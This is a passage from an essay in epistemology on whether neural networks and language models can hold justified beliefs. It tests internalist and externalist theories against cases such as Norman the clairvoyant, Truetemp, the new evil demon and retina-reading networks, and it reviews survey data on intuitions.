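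This reply is especially strong for networks. Nobody blames a network for what it learned from bad data, so if being blameless were enough for justification, every falsehood a network had absorbed would be a justified belief. An internalist could restrict the argument to believers who can deserve blame, but then it would apply to a network only if the network could be responsible for what it believes.

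Forgotten evidence is another problem for access internalists, and a network has usually lost all of its evidence. Suppose Sally believes that broccoli is healthy because she read it somewhere, but she has forgotten whether the source was reputable. If justification depends only on what she can now detect, her belief is equally justified whichever kind of source it was, so forgetting a bad source can make a belief more justified. If the two cases differ in justification, then justification depends partly on her past. Feldman and Conee are willing to say that the belief may be justified even if the source was disreputable, perhaps by the conscious quality of her recollection. Similarly, a detectable sense of confidence might justify a model's belief, whether the model learned it from guidebooks or from a prankster. But their suggestion relies on something conscious, which a network may not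 have.

Another argument for access is that justification should guide belief. Carl Ginet argued that people must be able to respond as they ought to, so they must be able to tell when they lack justification. Michael Huemer argued similarly that if everything relevant seems the same to someone in two cases, it can't be that they ought to believe something in one and withhold belief in the other.

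Timothy Williamson replies that no interesting condition is always detectable by the person in it. In his example, someone feels cold at dawn and warms up so gradually that they notice no change from one second to the next, but by noon they feel warm. Williamson holds that knowledge requires a margin for error, so if they know that they feel cold at one moment, they must still feel cold a second later. If they always knew when they felt cold, they would know it at that second too, so they would also feel cold a second after that, and so on until noon. But at noon they feel warm, so at some point they must have felt cold without being in a position to know it.

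If Williamson is right, rules about inner states can also fail to guide people. "Don't go to bed angry" may apply to someone who hasn't noticed that they are angry. Internalists then can't object to external conditions merely because believers sometimes can't detect them. Some philosophers reject his argument, and others accept it but hold that people always have justification to believe the truth about whether their beliefs are justified.

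Guidance may also require less than Ginet supposed. Developers might train a model to answer when an internal confidence signal is strong and to say "I don't know" when it is weak. The signal would then control what the model says, even if the model had no beliefs about the signal. An engineer could reasonably call this guidance. Ginet would say that the model conforms to a rule without being able to tell what the rule requires. To meet his demand, the model would have to detect the signal as well as respond to it.

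*Justification and epistemic agency* (Pearson, 2023) explains the appeal of internalism in terms of agency. It responds to *Radical Externalism* (Srinivasan, 2020), which describes believers much like those in the standard cases against externalism, except that the externalist's verdict about them seems intuitively right. According to Pearson, internalist intuitions reflect a desire to acknowledge the agency people have when they can meet the standards they are accountable to. A deceived person who handled all the available evidence well has met the standards within reach, and calling their beliefs unjustified seems to overlook this.

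In *The normative significance of epistemic agency*, Pearson (2024) argues that epistemic agency is centrally the ability to justify one's beliefs. This ability depends on two more basic ones: setting the context for assessing a belief, and conditionalizing on evidence, which means revising one's confidence by the rules of probability when new evidence comes in. A language model does something like conditionalizing within a conversation, since a new document can change its answers.

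A model is less clearly accountable for its beliefs. When it makes mistakes, users complain and developers retrain it, but nobody thinks the model owes them a correction. If it isn't accountable, it lacks agency in Pearson's sense, and denying that its beliefs are justified doesn't slight it. That would remove this motive for applying an internalist standard to the model, but it wouldn't show that the model's beliefs are unjustified. A philosopher who thinks agency requires only a capacity to respond to evidence, for example, could count the model as an agent much more easily.

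Part of the dispute may be about the word "justified". Bradley (2025), in *Context-sensitive epistemic justification*, argues that the meaning of such words depends partly on context, and that this dissolves much of the disagreement between internalists and externalists. If a model learned a belief from forged guidebooks, one person might ask whether it should hold that belief given all the facts, and another whether it handled its information well. The answer to the first question could be no and the answer to the second yes, without contradiction. But anyone who asks the second question assumes that the model has a perspective from which it can handle information well or badly.

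### Regress, infants and animals

Requiring a believer to be able to tell that its grounds are adequate threatens to start a regress. Suppose a model is justified in believing that Koraku-en is in Okayama only if it justifiably believes that the guidebook page is good enough evidence. That second belief would require a further justified belief that the model's grounds for trusting the page are good enough, and so on in an endless series that no believer can complete.

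An internalist can avoid requiring infinitely many beliefs by requiring only that the model have justification to believe each proposition in the series, whether or not it ever thinks about it. However, each proposition is more complicated than the one before, and it isn't clear how anyone could have justification to believe something too complicated for them to grasp. Requiring access only to the grounds avoids the regress, since a believer can be aware of a guidebook page without having assessed it.

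In *A New Problem for Internalism*, Carmichael argues that internalism has another strange consequence. If it is true, someone could learn a specific fact about the outside world, such as that a tree is growing in the quad, just by introspection and reasoning, without checking. One possible reply is that knowing about one's justification for a belief doesn't itself justify the belief. The consequence sounds a little less absurd for a language model, which can consult only its own states when someone just asks where the garden is. But finding that it was confident about Okayama would hardly give the model new evidence about Japan.

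Requiring believers to have access to the adequacy of their reasons also seems to rule out justified beliefs in infants and animals. When a parent tells a toddler that the dog is outside, the toddler seems to learn where the dog is, despite having no view about whether parents are reliable and perhaps lacking the concept of evidence. Some internalists reply that a child can meet their requirements. Others propose a sliding scale with lower standards for children, because nobody can expect them to scrutinise reasons as adults do.

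If a toddler's belief is justified, then justification doesn't always require believers to assess their grounds, which removes one objection to saying that a network's beliefs are justified. This helps language models less if the requirement depends on a believer's abilities. Toddlers are then excused because they can't assess their grounds, but a language model can write a competent page on why guidebooks go wrong, so it might have to do what an adult does. A small network that only sorts photographs would be excused for the same reason as a toddler, though it is less clear that it has any beliefs.

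### Justification as the ability to give reasons

Most recent epistemologists separate being justified in a belief from the activity of justifying it. Robert Audi, for example, compared a justified believer to a little child, who can have a good character without being able to defend it. Leite (2004) argues in *On Justifying and Being Justified* that this separation misrepresents what it is to hold a belief for a reason.

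Leite rejects the view that the basis of a belief is settled in advance, usually by its causes, and that a person who gives reasons is reporting that basis. He points out that people don't usually treat reasons this way. If someone asks a juror whether she is prepared to rest her belief in a suspect's innocence on a convicted felon's word, she thinks about whether his word is good enough and takes a stand, rather than investigating her own psychology. If the basis were fixed independently of such stands, she could sensibly say that her belief is based on the testimony but that she doesn't base it on the testimony, because the testimony is worthless, a statement Leite finds incoherent.

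Leite concludes that holding a belief for a reason involves endorsing the reason and being committed to giving up the belief, or hedging it and looking for something better, if the reason turns out to be bad. This commitment also has to help explain what the person thinks and does, which rules out someone who is rationalising. Leite proposes that, for a normal adult, being justified means being able to defend the belief with reasons that really support it and to answer objections, given enough time and a clear head. The defence doesn't have to be eloquent, so a mechanic can defend a diagnosis by tapping a part and telling the customer to listen. Someone who argues brilliantly from bad reasons isn't justified, which makes Leite's view partly externalist.

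Leite's account also suits language models in a way that access internalism doesn't. Leite believes that he lives in the United States and could easily defend this belief, but he doubts that it is based on any particular reasons. A model's belief that Koraku-en is in Okayama may be similar. If a user asked why it believed this, it might mention that Okayama Castle stands across the river. If the user objected that there is a Korakuen in Tokyo, it might explain that that is a different garden. On Leite's account, these reasons need not have produced the original answer, so a model with no introspective access to the causes of its answer might still be able to justify it.

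But the model would have to be committed to its reasons. It should reconsider if the user showed that it had confused two castles, but not merely because the user sounded annoyed. If it would have defended Osaka just as fluently had the user suggested it, the model isn't committed to the reasons it gives. The belief's causes are also relevant, because Leite denies that someone is justified if they already hold the belief on an irrational basis, such as wishful thinking. So it could matter whether the model's answer came from a shallow association between gardens and cities.

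Gilbert Harman thought that people often believe things for good reasons that they can't identify. Leite answers that if someone clear-headed can come up with only bad reasons, the good reasons merely influenced that person. This may be the right way to assess the person, but a reliabilist can accept it and still say that the belief itself is justified.

Berger, Nanay and Quilty-Dunn (2018), in *Unconscious Perceptual Justification*, object that requiring believers to represent and verbalise their reasons is too strict. A squirrel that sees a predator arguably believes that a predator is there without thinking of what it sees as a reason. They add that the ability to give reasons is more plausibly required for having a justified belief than for having justification to believe something. If so, a model that couldn't defend its answer might still have justification to believe it.

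Leite accepts that his account leaves out animals and very young children, whose beliefs he regards as neither justified nor unjustified. At 18 months, Leite's son thought that airplanes overhead were geese, and nobody supposed that the boy was obliged to give up this belief. Leite doesn't mind if people call a dog's belief "justified" when it responds to good evidence, provided they recognise that the dog's status differs from an adult's. A network that couldn't make commitments would have the same status as the dog.

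Robert Brandom goes further and argues that only those who take part in the practice of giving reasons can have beliefs at all. Following Sellars, he compares a person who sees that something is red with a parrot that reliably squawks "red" at red things. The person's remark implies that the thing is coloured, rules out its being green, and can serve as a reason for further claims. The parrot's squawk commits it to nothing, so despite its reliability the parrot has no belief to justify. Yet Brandom also wrote that "one can be justified without being able to justify". He requires believers to take part in the practice, but not to be able to defend every belief.

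The small networks that sorted photographs of faces are clearly like the parrot, because they produced a number and could do nothing further with it. A language model can infer from "Koraku-en is in Okayama" that the garden is in Japan and not in Osaka, and it can use the claim to plan a trip. It therefore takes part in the practice if making the right inferences is enough. But if participants must also undertake commitments that others can hold them to, we have to ask again whether a language model can be held accountable.

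Brandom's condition implies that infants and animals have no beliefs, which counts against it because many people will find that hard to accept. He also argues against relying on reliability alone, on the grounds that a method may be reliable across one range of situations and unreliable across another, so objective probabilities can't give a stable answer to whether a belief is knowledge. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that this doesn't undermine an account on which knowledge requires a belief to track the truth, if the account defines tracking in terms of conditional probabilities.

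### Whether the believer must be conscious

Brandom holds that the use of concepts, rather than the capacity to feel, separates a genuine observer from a parrot. Declan Smithies, in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), argues instead that phenomenal consciousness is the basis of all epistemic justification, a claim that a reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called surprisingly strong. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting coffee. Zombies are imaginary duplicates of people that process information and behave exactly as people do but experience nothing. Smithies argues that they would have no justified beliefs and would know nothing about the world.

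Smithies's post *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* explains why he thinks zombies lack beliefs. A speaker's brain represents principles of grammar that the speaker may never have heard of. A linguistics student can sincerely deny one of these principles without being irrational, though it would be irrational to deny it while believing it. Smithies explains the difference by saying that believing something means being disposed to judge it consciously when one considers it. The brain's representation of grammar doesn't give rise to such judgements, and neither does anything in a zombie. He says zombies have "z-liefs", to which no standard of rationality applies.

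Stephen Stich explained the difference without mentioning consciousness. He held that beliefs combine with one another in inference, while states like the grammatical one stay isolated. By this standard, a network might have beliefs. Smithies responds with the example of a person who infers from a principle that Chomsky is mistaken, though they aren't disposed to judge the principle true. This seems irrational, so combining with beliefs in inference isn't enough to make a state a belief. However, the trouble is that the person's inferences don't match their judgements. A functionalist could make the same criticism of a model that relied on a claim it wouldn't affirm, so Smithies needs a further argument that judgement has to be conscious.

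One contributor to a *Book Symposium* on Smithies's work imagined a zombie that would become conscious in circumstances that never arise. If belief is a disposition to judge consciously, this zombie might have beliefs even though it is never conscious. The same argument could apply to a network that would be conscious only if engineers ran it in some unusual way.

In *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, Smithies argues that unconscious visual information doesn't justify belief. Blindsight patients don't form beliefs about things they can't consciously see until they have learned that their guesses are reliable. This caution seems entirely reasonable, but if unconscious visual information justified belief, they would be ignoring good evidence. Berger, in *Consciousness and its place in epistemology*, suggests that the patients may be irrational without being at fault, because unconscious perception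 may justify unconscious beliefs that conflict with their conscious ones. A simpler reply is that patients who are used to seeing things consciously have a special reason to distrust hunches that come without conscious experience. A network that never had experiences has no such reason, so we can learn little about it from the patients' caution.

Smithies also argues that if unconscious information could justify a belief without justifying any belief about itself, someone could be justified in thinking, "There is an X here, and I have no justification to believe that there is," which he thinks nobody could be. Berger notes that some philosophers allow such combinations when a person has misleading evidence about what their evidence supports. Even if Smithies is right, a model that said "Koraku-en is in Okayama, but I can't tell what my answer rests on" wouldn't be making this mistake. People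 can fail to know what their grounds are without doubting that they have any, as many do when they name the capital of France.

Theories that explain justification by how things seem, such as phenomenal conservatism, apply only to subjects to whom things seem a certain way. Chris Tucker describes a seeming as an experience that feels as if it assures someone that its content is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* reports that he still allows, as Jack Lyons does in different terms, that someone without any visual consciousness might have visual seemings. Berit Brogaard disagrees. Even if Tucker is right, it doesn't follow that something could seem true to a system with no experiences at all, because a person without visual consciousness may be conscious in other ways.

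Berger, Nanay and Quilty-Dunn defend unconscious justification partly with the case of P.S., a patient whom Marshall and Halligan described in 1988. Brain damage left her unaware of the left side of what she looked at. The researchers showed her two pictures of a house, one with flames coming from its left side. She said the houses were the same and it was silly to ask which she would rather live in, but when pressed, she chose the one that wasn't burning about 75% to 80% of the time. She seems to have unconsciously seen a good reason for her choice, though Ian Phillips has questioned whether she saw the flames unconsciously or was merely reluctant to report them.

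The main argument in *Unconscious Perceptual Justification* is a dilemma that doesn't depend on this patient. If consciousness isn't a matter of what a state does in the mind, it is a mystery why only conscious states could justify beliefs. If it is, the roles described by the leading theories don't explain this either. On global workspace theory, for example, a perception is conscious when it is available to many systems across the brain. This gives the perception more influence, but a state can be influential without being a good reason, as a narcissist's high opinion of himself shows. On higher-order theories, a perception is conscious when the perceiver is suitably aware of it, and it's hard to see why adding the thought "I see red" would make seeing red better evidence. Smithies can reply that the link between consciousness and justification is basic and that explanation has to stop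 somewhere. This position is coherent but gives a sceptic little reason to accept the link.

In *Perceptual Consciousness Plays No Epistemic Role*, Berger also denies that consciousness is sufficient for perception to provide evidence. If Berger is right, proving that a network is conscious wouldn't show that its beliefs are justified.

In *Unconscious Evidence*, Lyons argues that an unconscious belief can be evidence if it belongs to the person, but not if it belongs only to a subsystem. In separate work, Lyons (2020) questions the common assumption that experiences serve as reasons for perceptual beliefs or even cause them. Applying the distinction between person and subsystem to a network would require saying what belongs to the system as a whole. A unit that detects capital letters would presumably be just a part. A representation of where Koraku-en is would be a better candidate for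 a state of the whole system if the model used it to answer questions, plan trips and correct mistakes.

These views have different consequences for a network that is definitely not conscious and for one that might be:

| View | Network that isn't conscious | Network whose status is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Smithies | Has no beliefs that could be justified, however accurate it is | May have some, but only if it is conscious |
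| Theories based on seemings | Gets no justification from seemings, if these have to be felt | May get some, but only if things seem some way to it |
| Berger, Nanay and Quilty-Dunn | May have justification if its states do the right work | Same verdict |
| Lyons | May have evidence if the relevant beliefs belong to the whole system | Same verdict |

The verdicts in the last two rows go beyond the original arguments, which concern unconscious states in people who are otherwise conscious. The dilemma about consciousness supports this extension better than the case of P.S. does, because the rest of a person's conscious life has no special role in the dilemma.

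When we don't know whether a network is conscious, the probability that its belief is justified depends on both how likely the network is to be conscious and how likely justification is to require consciousness. Suppose someone gives Smithies's requirement a 50% chance of being correct, gives a network a 10% chance of being conscious, treats these as independent, and is sure that the network's belief meets every other condition. They should then give the belief a 55% chance of being justified (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1). Raising the chance of consciousness to 20% would raise this only to 60%, whereas an argument that completely refuted Smithies's requirement would raise it to 100%.

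## Thought experiments about believers who cannot say why, and surveys of how people judge them

Much of the debate about access relies on stories about imaginary people who are right without knowing how. A philosopher describes such a person, asks whether the belief is justified or counts as knowledge, and treats the natural answer as evidence for or against a theory. A network that correctly places Koraku-en in Okayama but can't identify its grounds for that belief seems to resemble these people. However, judgments about the stories depend on their details, and only some of those details apply to networks.

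### Norman the clairvoyant

In 1980, BonJour described Norman, a clairvoyant who is completely reliable about certain subjects but has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance causes him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York City. BonJour expected readers to find this belief unjustified. He used the case against externalists, who seemed committed to calling the belief knowledge and therefore justified.

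The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Some externalists insist that Norman's belief is justified. Others say that he knows where the president is even though his belief isn't rational, and conclude that knowledge doesn't require justification. A third group holds that justification requires both reliability and something internal that Norman lacks.

When someone simply asks a language model where Koraku-en is, the model is in a similar position to Norman, with a correct answer and no evidence to point to. But developers usually test a model on many questions before releasing it, while nobody has checked Norman's clairvoyance.

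That record gives the developers a reason to trust the model, but it doesn't obviously give the model one. Testing usually comes after training, so the weights don't reflect the results unless the developers train the model further, though they can also describe the results in a prompt. Suppose Norman's friends had secretly recorded his predictions for a year and found every one correct. They would have good grounds for believing him about the president, but anyone who thought Norman unjustified before would presumably still think so.

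Moon, in *How to Use Cognitive Faculties You Never Knew You Had*, describes a Detective Norman who has picked up evidence over the years that he is clairvoyant. Sherlock Holmes would draw that conclusion from the evidence, but Detective Norman has only Watson's abilities and never does. Moon finds his belief about the president unjustified too. A model would be like Detective Norman if its training text contained reports of its own accuracy but it couldn't connect them with the answer it was giving.

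These cases suggest that believers must be able to work out that their belief came from a reliable source. Moon rejects this requirement, partly because infants seem to know things without meeting it, and argues that Norman's problem is a defeater, which is a reason to give up a belief. For example, Paula knows she has taken a drug that makes half the people who take it hallucinate guitars. She then sees a real guitar. Her eyes are working perfectly, but she ought to doubt them, so her belief that a guitar is in front of her isn't justified. Norman, if he is otherwise an ordinary adult, should be equally suspicious of a belief about the president that has no apparent source. BonJour stipulated that Norman has no reason to doubt his power, but Moon notes that Alvin Goldman and Alvin Plantinga found it hard to imagine him without such a reason.

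Moon's explanation has different consequences for different networks. A small network that only sorts photographs has no background beliefs, so nothing it believes can count against its answers. A language model has been trained on many accounts of language models inventing facts. If it produces the title of an obscure article without a source in its input, it may be in Paula's position, and its belief that the article exists would be unjustified even if the article did exist. Its belief about Okayama is more likely to be justified, provided it has also learned that models are seldom wrong about famous places. So a model could lose justification by learning more about models. Likewise, Paula would have been justified if she had never heard what the drug does.

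Norman's belief also stands out from most of his others, which he got by looking, remembering or listening to people. When a language model answers questions without documents or tools, all its answers come from the weights, so "Okayama" doesn't stand out from the rest. In this respect the model is more like a baby using its eyes for the first time. Moon points out that everyone's faculties were once unfamiliar to them, so unfamiliarity alone can't rule out justification.

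Norman's case may also be a problem for some internalists. Jack Lyons, whom Moon quotes, uses a similar case against those who think that a belief has some justification whenever it seems true. Lyons imagines suddenly acquiring a shark's ability to sense electric fields, so that it seems to him that something about his own size is behind a wall. He thinks he wouldn't be justified in believing it. If he is right, giving a network seemings wouldn't be enough to justify its answers, even if someone knew how to do it.

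### Truetemp and his implant

In a thought experiment Keith Lehrer published in 1990, a surgeon has implanted an accurate thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head that causes him to have correct thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp doesn't know the device is there. He is slightly puzzled about why he thinks of the temperature so often, but he never checks a thermometer. He now accepts, correctly, that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer held that Truetemp doesn't know this, even though a reliable process produced the belief, and concluded that reliabilism about knowledge is false.

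A reliabilist can reply that Truetemp does know the temperature. Other externalists have looked for something besides reasons that is missing in cases like this. Moon lists several proposals, including the right kind of origin, a properly functioning faculty, and integration with the believer's other abilities, but thinks that none of them explains why Norman is unjustified.

Integration is the most interesting of these for networks. Truetemp's device worked before it was implanted in him, and it sends its readings to a mind that developed without it. Training, by contrast, adjusts a network's weights together, and a model that has learned that Koraku-en is in Okayama can use that fact to plan a trip or correct a map. A fact that engineers insert into a trained network would be much more like Truetemp's implant.

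Truetemp could also have looked at a thermometer. A model with a search engine can do something similar, though a model with no tools can't, and it may be fair to criticise a model that can search for not checking a doubtful answer. A reliabilist can accept this criticism because it concerns how the model formed the belief, and answering from memory and answering after a search are different processes with different error rates.

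### Chicken-sexers and a network that reads retinas

Philosophers often mention chicken-sexers, people who reliably sort male chicks from female ones without any idea how they do it. Presumably they respond to cues they can't consciously identify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such examples have convinced some philosophers that a person can know something without being justified or rational in believing it. Many reliabilists would say that the sorter's beliefs are also justified.

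Researchers at Google built something similar almost by accident while studying heart disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients to predict age, blood pressure, smoking and sex. Eye doctors couldn't tell a patient's sex from such photographs. On photographs from two further groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients, the networks had an AUC of 0.97 for sex, which means that given one man's photograph and one woman's, each picked at random, they would rate the man's as more likely to be male about 97% of the time.

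*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a paper from March 2026, reports an AUC of 0.97 as 97% accuracy, which is a different measure. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then trained a network, described in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, that identified sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs from the same source as its training data. Its accuracy was 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere, and 69.4% when disease affected the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision.

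Finding out what such networks respond to has proved much harder. Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions that mattered most for each prediction, and the maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. However, they made the maps with separate, smaller networks, so the maps are only indirect evidence about the networks that scored 0.97.

Other researchers measured the eyes themselves by hand and found, for example, that women's optic discs are more oval and that one of the main arteries runs closer to the fovea in women. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school* reports that a combination of such measurements had an AUC of 0.779 when used to tell sex in young adults.

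Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a network as a source of ideas. They trained one to classify sex, leaving out diseased eyes so that it couldn't exploit diseases that are commoner in one sex. Maps of what it responded to suggested 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, then tested the nine that survived on another 400. Five held up:

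- Men's retinas had a greater total length of blood vessels.
- Their vessels had more branches.
- Their vessels also had more nodes.
- Vessels covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina in men.
- The area around the optic disc was darker in men.

They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. According to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), the ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from roughly 50%, no better than chance, to 66% after training.

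These differences between eyes are real, but the network may not use them. Its cues could also differ from those of the Google networks, which were trained on over 500 times as many photographs and performed much better. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), the same group trained networks on photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes. The maps highlighted the central retina in women, and the optic disc and outlying vessels in men. The paper warns that such maps show which regions a network relies on, but not which features it uses there.

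The retinal networks resemble chicken-sexers in performance. They are reliable, at least on familiar kinds of photographs, and even specialists don't fully know which cues they use. But chicken-sexers are people with beliefs about chicks, whereas a network that only produces a score for each photograph is, like Brandom's parrot, hard to count as a believer. A working chicken-sexer also presumably learns that the sorting is usually correct, which an access internalist can count as evidence. The networks received a correct label for every training photograph, but the corrections changed their weights without leaving them any memory of having been right.

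After training, one of the ophthalmologists might say, "This is probably a man, because it's dark around the optic disc." The doctor can identify and defend this reason, but a doctor who relies on such reasons makes more mistakes than the network. An access internalist can accept this, because a weak cue justifies only a tentative belief. Suppose a patient's record had lost the entry for sex and nobody could ask. A reliabilist would regard the network's answer as better supported, while an access internalist would say that only the doctor had any support.

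### Nour at the dinner table

Amia Srinivasan's Racist Dinner Table, from *Radical Externalism*, is meant to support externalism, whereas Norman and Truetemp are meant to count against it. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a university friend. Her friend's father is polite and generous, and everyone gets along, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She can't recall anything he did that would support this, and would say that she "just knows". He is racist, and Nour has subconsciously picked up subtle cues in his behaviour. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified.

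Neither Nour nor Norman can cite evidence, so an access internalist seems to have to treat them alike. An internalist could try to separate them by pointing out that Nour has a lifetime's experience of reading people and may remember having been right about them before. She also consciously saw and heard the host, even if she can't say which parts of his behaviour gave him away. These replies are reasonable, but they move towards the view that a believer can have evidence without being able to identify it.

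Suppose a language model reads a transcript of the dinner and concludes that the host is probably prejudiced, but can't pick out the right remarks when a user asks which ones it is relying on. If small features of the host's wording produced its answer, the model has responded to evidence in much the way Nour did. This case is more favourable to the model than the bare question about Koraku-en, because the evidence is in the prompt.

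The model has no personal history of meeting people and finding out what they were like, though its training text may contain plenty of other people's. The host, too, may "just know" that Arabs are dangerous. He and Nour might be equally sure and equally unable to give good reasons, but only her belief comes from sensitivity to the facts. Similarly, two models might give the same correct answer about this host, one because it responds to what he said and the other because it has learned to call people with certain accents racist. An externalist can easily explain why only the first model's belief is justified. Readers can tell that Nour's hunch is a good one because Srinivasan tells them where it came from, but with a real network somebody has to find that out.

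### The new evil demon

Lehrer and Stewart Cohen published a different objection to reliabilism in 1983. In their thought experiment, a demon systematically deceives someone about the world, though that person's inner life is exactly like yours. The victim's ways of forming beliefs are therefore unreliable. A simple version of reliabilism implies that the victim's beliefs are unjustified, but to many philosophers the victim seems just as justified as you are.

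Engineers can recreate the evil demon thought experiment with neural networks. They can run two copies of a model and give each the same web page, which says that Koraku-en is closed today for repairs. The first copy is connected to a real search engine, and the garden really is closed. The second is in a simulation where all the pages are forged, and the garden is open. Both copies have the same weights, input and activations, so an internalist should say that they are equally justified in believing that the garden is closed. A simple reliabilist has to say that the second copy isn't justified, because trusting search results in the simulation doesn't reliably lead to true beliefs.

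The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ways for reliabilists to avoid this verdict. Goldman once proposed judging a process by how well it would work in normal environments, meaning those that fit our general beliefs about the world. Search results are mostly genuine in such environments, so both copies would be justified. Majors and Sawyer proposed judging a process by its reliability in the believer's "home world", the environment that gives the believer's thoughts their content. For a language model, that would plausibly be the world its training text was about, which is the same for both copies because they had the same training.

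The home-world proposal gives a less plausible result for a model trained only on fabrications. If text about an invented country gave the model's words their meaning, its beliefs about that country might count as reliably formed in its home world, though few people would call them justified. Goldman's proposal avoids this result, but internalists object that both proposals still make justification depend on something outside the believer, and some externalists think both give up what made reliabilism attractive.

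Other externalists accept that the victim's beliefs aren't justified. Some argue that a person who really sees a tree has a better reason to believe it is there than a person who hallucinates one, even if neither could tell the difference. Others call the victim rational, or merely excused, rather than justified.

It's easy to sympathise with the demon's victim, because you can imagine being one: everything would look and feel as it does now, and you would be doing your best. If a network has no experiences, nothing looks or feels any way to it, so an internalist who relies on that sympathy can't extend the verdict to the second copy. A mentalist still could, by arguing that the copies share the relevant non-conscious mental states. The parallel is also weaker when the network is only asked where the garden is. With no forged page involved, any deception must have happened during training,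 and the case becomes one of lost evidence.

### Lay judgements about Truetemp

These arguments all rely on judgements about cases, so it matters whether people share those judgements and how easily they change. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg reported in 2008 that people's judgements about Truetemp changed with the story they had read just before. In the version they used, a falling rock, rather than a surgeon, gives Charles a perfect sense of temperature. Students rated the statement that he knows the temperature from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ratings were lower among students who had just read a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemistry professor learns from a leading journal that mixing two cleaning products makes a poisonous gas. They were higher among students who had just read about Dave, who has a "special feeling" about coin flips and is right half the time.

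In 2010 Jennifer Wright reported similar effects, using yes-or-no questions and both the rock and the surgeon. If readers' verdicts depend on what they read first, philosophers shouldn't use those verdicts to refute reliabilism.

Other researchers have since repeated these experiments with much larger groups, recruited online:

| Experiment | After a clear case of knowledge | Truetemp first | After a clear case of ignorance |
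|---|---|---|---|
| Swain and colleagues, rock, average rating | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Repeat with 1,626 people | 3.47 | 3.61 | 3.53 |
| Wright, rock, share saying he knows | 40% | not reported | 55% |
| Repeat with 740 people | 41% | 39% | 57% |
| Wright, surgeon, share saying he knows | 57% | not reported | 84% |
| Repeat with 555 people | 65% | 61% | 68% |

The effect nearly vanished in the first repeat, and the differences in the third weren't statistically significant. Only the second repeat found the difference Wright reported, and even there, judgements were about the same whether people read the clear case of knowledge or Truetemp first. Three further attempts, one in Polish and two in English, found no effect of order on the version by Swain and colleagues. The second repeat's result may be a fluke, or order may matter only for some wordings. Either way, little evidence now supports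 the original claim that these judgements are unstable.

Knobe (2021) describes how much attention the early reports of unstable intuitions attracted. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests instead that people hold several conflicting intuitions, each of which may be quite stable. This fits Truetemp well, since someone can feel both that a man who is always right about the temperature must know it and that a man with no reason for his opinion can't know it.

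Although these judgements are stable, people disagree. Lehrer thought it clear that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, but when people read about the surgeon first, 61% said that he does. For the rock it was 39%. These figures come from separate experiments, and the stories differ in several ways, including a statement in the surgeon's version that the process is reliable, so they don't show that the source of the ability made the difference. That is worth testing directly, because training a neural network is more like the surgeon's deliberate work than like a falling rock. The wording of the question or the choice of answers may matter too. People who read about the rock first gave an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, yet most people in the other experiment said "no" to the same story when they had to choose.

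The participants also judged whether Charles knows something, not whether his belief is justified. Philosophers who think chicken-sexers have knowledge without justification would want separate answers to the two questions. So I think the cases are more useful for identifying features that might matter for networks, such as a defeater or a suitable origin, than for providing verdicts that we can apply to networks unchanged.

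### What philosophers and computer scientists say

Professional philosophers are divided as well. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. PhilPapers' *Epistemic justification* reports that, of the 1,621 respondents on justification, 50.5% accepted or leaned towards externalism and 35.7% internalism. About 6% accepted a combination of views, and about 8% were undecided. The balance had hardly changed since 2009. Among all those surveyed, the share who chose externalism alone went from 42.8% to 42.9%, and the share for internalism alone from 26.4% to 27.9%.

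Someone who thinks justification requires both a reliable process and good reasons within the believer's reach is an externalist, but could deny that Norman's belief or a network's is justified. So these figures don't show that half of philosophers would call either belief justified. They do show that neither internalism nor externalism is settled opinion among philosophers.

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked about language models directly. They worked out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would each require of a model, and surveyed 105 people, of whom about half considered themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. Respondents read a story in which a scientist uses forensic and DNA analysis to establish that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated informal versions of the definitions from 1 to 5. In the table, 4 and 5 count as agreement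 and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

| Definition of knowledge | What a language model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief that fits with one's other beliefs | High confidence in a truth and in everything that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | High confidence in a truth, and a rationale or other partial explanation of its answer | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
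| A basic state that can't be defined by other conditions | The proposition is in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True belief that comes from intellectual virtue | High confidence in a truth, caused only by aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps with correct predictions | Probably believing the truth and its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

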